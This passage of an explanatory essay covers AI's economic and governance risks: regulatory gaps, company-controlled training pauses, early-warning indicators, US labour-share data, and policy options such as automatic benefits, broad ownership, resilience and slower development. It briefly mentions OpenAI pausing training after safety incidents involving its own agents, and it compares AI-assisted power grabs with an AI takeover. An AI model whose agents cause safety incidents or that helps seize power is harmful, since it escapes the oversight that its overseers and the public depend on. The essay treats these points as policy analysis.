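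These laws address safety, discrimination and openness. They neither limit how quickly employers can replace people nor provide an income for those who lose their jobs, so a company could obey all of them and still cause the labour-market disruption that Barr described.

Other arrangements had less force. The White House accord that leading AI companies joined in September was voluntary, so a company that broke it might lose the government's goodwill but would not be fined for doing so. Britain had no AI bill. The United States and China had agreed on a channel for discussing AI, which they could use to warn each other about an accident or explain that an attack was not deliberate. The direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis served a similar purpose and didn't limit either country's weapons.

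At the Bangkok meetings, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that his children's toys were more heavily regulated than the "literal superintelligence" he worked on. Anthropic had shown no system that meets the usual definition of superintelligence, and California's law did apply to large developers. But his comparison is fair when it comes to testing before release. An approved laboratory must test children's products before American toy makers can sell them, while no federal law requires an independent test before a company releases an advanced AI model.

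### Pauses that companies control

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It changed this commitment in 2026, so that it would not necessarily pause if a competitor was close behind. In September, it also proposed that the leading companies find a way to pause together, according to Broadband Breakfast. The two positions are consistent if a company believes that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. But until its rivals agree, Anthropic's commitment to the public is weaker than it was before the change.

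OpenAI suspended part of its training in August and September 2026 after safety incidents involving its own agents. This is evidence that a leading company can stop despite competition. But the pauses were temporary, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. If capabilities double every four months, two weeks without progress delays them by about a ninth of a doubling. A short pause can be long enough to fix a particular weakness, but it gives a legislature almost no extra time.

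An incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, gives a rough measure of how quickly people can respond when something goes wrong. The access happened on 18 June 2026 and was discovered in August. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

More than half of that time passed before anyone discovered the access. If it was discovered on 1 August, it had gone undetected for 44 days, and the government learned of it 40 days later. If it was discovered on 31 August, the figures are 74 and 10 days. New York's 72-hour reporting limit didn't apply to this case, but such a limit would have saved at most 37 days. Even an immediate report would have reached the government more than six weeks after the access happened. Reporting deadlines are useful, but faster detection would have saved more time in this case.

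### Is this early or late?

Governments were arguably behaving normally. Neither Barr nor Georgieva saw widespread job losses, and officials usually study a problem before they spend large sums on it. Lawmakers had also moved much faster than their predecessors. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas British mills operated for 62 years before the government appointed its first factory inspectors. A benefit designed in 2023 might have gone to the wrong people, since few people could have predicted then which occupations AI would affect first.

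Korinek gave the opposing view when the economists released their statement. He said societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but might have only a few years to adapt to AI, so governments that wait for certainty will be too late. His argument can hold even if AI has not yet damaged the labour market, because it depends on whether preparation takes longer than the damage takes to occur.

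Suppose a state needs four years to replace its unemployment computer system. If a wave of job losses begins in two years, a replacement started today would be finished two years too late, even if unemployment is low now. If the wave begins in ten years, the state has six years to spare. The state can't tell from current job figures which case it is in.

That makes some delays easier to defend than others. Legislatures can reasonably wait to set exact tax rates and payments, because they can do it quickly and nobody yet knows how much income will move from workers to owners. Training inspectors, developing ways to detect AI incidents and building new claims systems take much longer. Governments were late with these, and most would be worth having even if AI fell short of expectations. In Warsh's investment bust, for example, people would also lose their jobs and apply for help through the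 same old computer systems.

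## What would warn of a tipping point, and what can be prepared beforehand?

A government can't use job figures to estimate how long it has to prepare, because they measure damage that has already happened. Ecologists have the same problem with lakes and fisheries, which can look healthy until shortly before they collapse, so they have looked for earlier warning signs.

### Slower recovery from small shocks

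Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009) describe a warning sign in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*. Near many thresholds, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances because the forces that push it back get weaker. A chair tipped back slightly drops onto its feet at once, but near its balance point it hangs for a moment before it falls back.

A simple equation shows what this does to the data:

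deviation next month = *a* × deviation this month + new shock

The number *a* is the part of a disturbance that remains a month later. It rises towards one as the system approaches the threshold.

| *a* | Months until half of a shock has faded | Typical swing, compared with a single shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.7 times |
| 0.95 | 14 | 3.2 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 times |

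Each month's reading also becomes more like the one before. A researcher can therefore look for slower, larger swings in ordinary records without knowing where the threshold is.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this on a lake in northern Michigan. They gradually added largemouth bass until bass replaced small fish as the dominant group in the food web. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. The researchers could recognise them partly because they could compare the lake with a neighbouring one they had left alone.

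One problem with using slower recovery as a warning sign is that there is no world economy without AI to compare with the real one. A more serious problem is that the method works best when pressure builds slowly and the system recovers quickly, and AI may reverse that. Suppose a labour market takes a year to absorb a wave of redundancies. If AI capabilities double every four months, they grow eightfold before anyone can measure the recovery. Comparing three such recoveries would take three years, during which capabilities would grow about 500-fold. A system that fails because pressure rises too fast may also tip with little or no slowing of its recovery beforehand.

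Employment figures would not show some thresholds approaching. In the earlier example of an office system that becomes cheaper than people once it does more than 400 jobs, staff numbers would not have fluctuated beforehand, but the cost of the system would have fallen steadily towards the cost of an employee. Comparing the price of AI for a given job with the pay for that job would give a better warning than employment figures.

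Recovery times could still be useful for individual occupations. If bookkeepers who lost their jobs used to find similar work in three months and now need nine, while electricians still need three, the market for bookkeepers is becoming less able to absorb shocks. A statistical office could publish such figures every quarter.

Makrehchi suggests watching whether forecasts of AI performance hold up. He considers AI to be on a normal path as long as simple trends keep predicting how well new systems perform, and abrupt failures of those predictions in many fields would suggest a break. This test would catch a sudden jump, but it could miss a self-improvement loop that had only just begun to sustain itself, since progress might stay on its old trend for a while.

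### No agreed alarm

Even a clear warning might not lead anyone to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when they sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it.

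Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm, as well as warning of a fire, lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too. He thought AI would have no equivalent, because experts would keep disagreeing about what each advance meant until very late. Experts can also misjudge their own field. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and he and his brother flew two years later.

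People may hesitate to respond to advances in AI, but that doesn't rule out building an alarm beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each advance may look too modest to justify a response.

Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August 2026 was about halfway to that trigger, but a company could change how it counts, and one company might count tasks while another counts hours. A trigger of this kind would need a common definition, an outside auditor and an agreed response.

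### Two tests for a break in growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a tipping point in economic statistics. He tested whether businesses spend a larger share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, a test Jones and Tonetti later applied to computer chips. If the price of computing falls by a fifth, total spending on it rises only if firms increase their purchases by more than a quarter.

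On the way to a singularity, productivity growth should also speed up, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and capital should take a rising share of income. Nordhaus found that capital's share was rising, but most of his tests were negative and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Because these tests cover the whole economy, a single impressive product is unlikely to cause a false alarm, but they would also be late to detect a change that began inside a few laboratories.

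Financial markets might react sooner, since investors try to anticipate the future. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. In a simple version of the theory,

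real interest rate = impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe

If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and expect growth of 2 per cent, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were sure that growth would be 10 per cent, the rate would be 11 per cent. Chow and colleagues found no rates near that level in bond markets and concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about ten years.

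The test is much weaker when investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 20 per cent chance that growth will be 10 per cent for the next 30 years and an 80 per cent chance that it will stay at 2 per cent. By the same theory, the 30-year rate rises only from 3 to about 3.7 per cent, because people still want savings in case the boom never comes. A rise that small could easily have another cause. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident a break is imminent, but they aren't good evidence that investors think one is unlikely.

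Expectations about AI could push interest rates up or down. *Trump's Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon* (Mena and Towfighi, 2026) reports Barr's view that AI could raise the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. He reasons that companies would invest more, and people would save less because they expected to earn more over their lives. But people who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would lower rates.

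### What the figures showed in late 2026

American figures gave no clear sign of a break, though the labour share, the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, was at a record low. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), down from 53.7 per cent [in the first quarter](#), which was already the lowest since the series began in 1947.

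In the November edition, however, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter and called that the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. A revision of a few tenths of a point is large compared with the quarterly changes.

By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all American income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share under 50 per cent, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two measures differ partly because the Bureau's figure covers only businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed, which assumes they earn as much per hour as employees.

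The decline began well before modern AI. The Bureau's measure stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until 2001. Barr said that measurement problems explain some of the fall since then, but that a clear downward trend remains after accounting for them, according to Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026). An economist quoted in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) blamed the decline on workers' weak bargaining power.

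The steep drop in the past year is easier to examine, because the labour share equals hourly pay divided by the value a worker produces in an hour. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for businesses, published in September. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Year to mid-2025 | Year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.1% | +2.1% |
| Hourly pay | +4.3% | +3.5% |
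| Prices of what businesses produce | +2.0% | +4.7% |
| Labour share | About 0% | About −3% |

Most of the drop came from prices, which rose much faster than in the year before, while pay rose more slowly. Productivity grew at the same rate in both years, so faster automation doesn't explain the drop. Later revisions raised the pay figures, so the true drop was probably smaller.

AI may still have contributed, but through the building boom rather than by replacing people. According to CursDeGuvernare, Barr said that AI companies' spending had put strong pressure on production costs and raised the prices of phones and games consoles. Tariffs, conflict in the Middle East and energy costs also pushed prices up, according to RISMedia's *Fed Will ‘Act Decisively’ to Raise Rates If Inflation Not Moderating* (2026). Rising prices for chips and construction are also relevant to another of Makrehchi's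 tests, which is whether computing power, energy and data still limit AI. At least some of them still did in 2026.

Productivity growth looked healthy but not unusual. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, but by only 2.1 per cent over the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2 per cent, above the 1.5 per cent of the previous 12 years and equal to the average since 1947. The best recent year was 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

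Productivity figures can confirm that a break has happened, but they would be slow to show it because quarterly growth varies so much. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, quarterly productivity growth for businesses, expressed as an annual rate, ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of about two points. A lasting rise of two percentage points would therefore take about a year of data to detect, and a rise of one point about four years.

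Real interest rates showed no sign of a break either. The Federal Reserve's main rate was just under 4 per cent in the autumn, and the Bureau's pay figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5 per cent over the year, so the real rate was half a per cent or less. This is only a rough guide, because the test by Chow and colleagues needs long-term rates. The yield on American ten-year inflation-linked bonds had already risen from about −1 per cent in 2021 to about 2 per cent in 2025. But central banks raised rates sharply in those years to fight inflation, and governments borrowed heavily, so the rise is weak evidence about AI.

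Barr described the overall labour market in September as stable, with relatively low unemployment. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people that month, about the same as in August, while job openings rose to 7.5 million. This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but much weaker evidence against a slower loss of jobs. If AI caused 100,000 extra layoffs a month, the monthly total would rise only from 1.6 to 1.7 million, but 1.2 million more people would lose their jobs each year. Companies can also cut jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

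Young people would feel that first, because they depend on new openings. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. They used payroll records to compare workers within the same firms, so downturns at particular companies are a less likely explanation. But the fall could also reflect technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic, or higher interest rates, which may have affected some kinds of work more than others. In November 2026, Barr still saw signs that AI was replacing young and inexperienced workers in some sectors, Asianet Newsable reports. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is the most specific to AI of these indicators, but it can't show whether the same will happen to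 older workers.

### What can wait for better AI

Some preparation may be wasted. If superintelligence arrives and does what people intend, it could solve many problems far better than anyone can today. If it doesn't do what people intend, most other plans will fail anyway. On this view, the only thing worth working on now is keeping AI under control.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, a scientist who searches for new drugs by hand today mainly helps patients who fall ill before that happens. They also think nanotechnology can mostly wait, although a few people should still study it. But they give two reasons why other problems can't wait.

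Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a politician or company head might use moderately capable AI to seize power. This is probably easier than a takeover by AI alone, since the AI would be helping people who already have money, staff or soldiers. A more capable system built later would not fix this, because the people who had seized power would control it.

The other is that some opportunities close early. The rules countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones they build later. The last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so a new one could still apply when companies begin to mine asteroids. An agreement to share power has to come before anyone knows who will win. Training people also takes time, and politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, so the people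 in charge when superintelligence arrives may already have their jobs.

Governments can sometimes postpone a problem until they have better help in solving it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, to allow time to work out fair rules with AI's help. They also recommend deciding early how AI should act in rare emergencies. For example, if a president gives an order that may violate the constitution, an AI system required to obey both needs a rule for how likely a violation must be before it refuses.

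This is a convincing answer to the idea that everything except control can wait. It is less useful for choosing what to do first, because it depends on guesses about the order in which AI will gain its abilities. Early rules can also be wrong, and a bad treaty might last 60 years, just as the one on outer space has.

### Comparing the proposals

A government doesn't know whether change will be sudden, gradual or modest, so a good policy should help in more than one of these cases and cost little if no sudden change comes.

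| Proposal | If change is sudden | If change is gradual | Cost if no break comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic benefits and taxes | Large help | Depends on the trigger | False alarms |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Little help unless it starts early | Large help | Lower returns for investors |
| Faster government use of AI | Some help | Some help | Small, apart from mistakes |
| Resilience measures | Large help if there is time to build them | Some help | Moderate, with other benefits |
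| Slower development | Large help | Limited help | Later gains from AI |

**Automatic benefits and taxes** adjust without waiting for a legislature. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the American government send people money once average unemployment over three months was half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That would work well in a sudden crisis. But if unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year for ten years, it would rise four points without ever triggering the payments. False alarms are also possible. Unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed.

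A tax rate tied to a statistic such as the labour share would suit gradual change better. In the invented economy where AI cut wages from 600 to 480, the government ended up 23 short after paying more in benefits. Raising the tax on other income from 15 to about 18.7 per cent would have covered this, and a law could raise the rate automatically as the labour share falls. But the latest figure may later be revised. A trigger set just below 53 per cent would have gone off in September 2026, when the Bureau reported 52.8, and the November revision would have cancelled it. An average over a year would be more reliable but slower to respond.

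**Broad ownership** would give people an income from AI even if it replaced their work. The richest 1 per cent of American households now own about a third of the country's household wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent, so if every asset gained the same percentage, the richest 1 per cent would gain about $17 for each dollar that went to the poorer half. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. If the fund kept its shares, it would own about 5 per cent of those companies after two years and 22 per cent after ten, so it would do little about a shock in the near future. These payments would also take a large part of investors' normal returns whether or not AI succeeded.

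*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a way to avoid that cost. AI companies would promise to share their profits if these became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of world output. The promise costs nothing if no break comes, but someone has to be able to enforce it against a company that has become extremely powerful. Payments from public funds are also hard to guarantee. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half.

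**Faster government use of AI** mostly means removing obstacles. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments relax their purchasing rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies before new models come out, and train officials now. Most of this would be worthwhile for ordinary paperwork. But a government could automate its mistakes. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used simple calculations rather than advanced AI, unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people on benefits.

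**Resilience measures** reduce the harm that AI can do once people have it. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling AI gets harder as more developers learn to build it. Societies therefore also need ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. To prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, a hospital could fix security flaws in its software, keep copies of its records offline and practise working without computers.

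In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If a dangerous task costs $1 million in computing power at first and becomes a widespread threat at $1,000, defenders have about five years when the cost falls fourfold a year, and three when it falls tenfold. The buffer is useful only if governments learn of the capability when it first appears, and it gives no protection against the company that has it first. But better software security and disease monitoring would be valuable even if no sudden change occurs, which makes this the easiest of the five proposals to justify now.

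**Slower development** would help most if the danger is the speed of change. It would do less to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, which could still happen over a longer time. It is also the most expensive proposal if no sudden change comes. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to global growth, as Georgieva estimates it could, a one-year delay would cost the world roughly $600 billion a year. Any medical advances from AI could also come later.

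A badly designed pause could make change more sudden. If companies stopped training new systems for a year while the stock of AI chips kept growing at 3.3-fold a year, they could restart with more than three times as much hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer that a leading country, or group of countries, build a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment, and promise to share the benefits with those behind. Rivals would have to believe that promise, and trying to build a lead could speed up the race.

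Employees could also slow development. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that AI researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that break agreed limits. The researchers would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their research.
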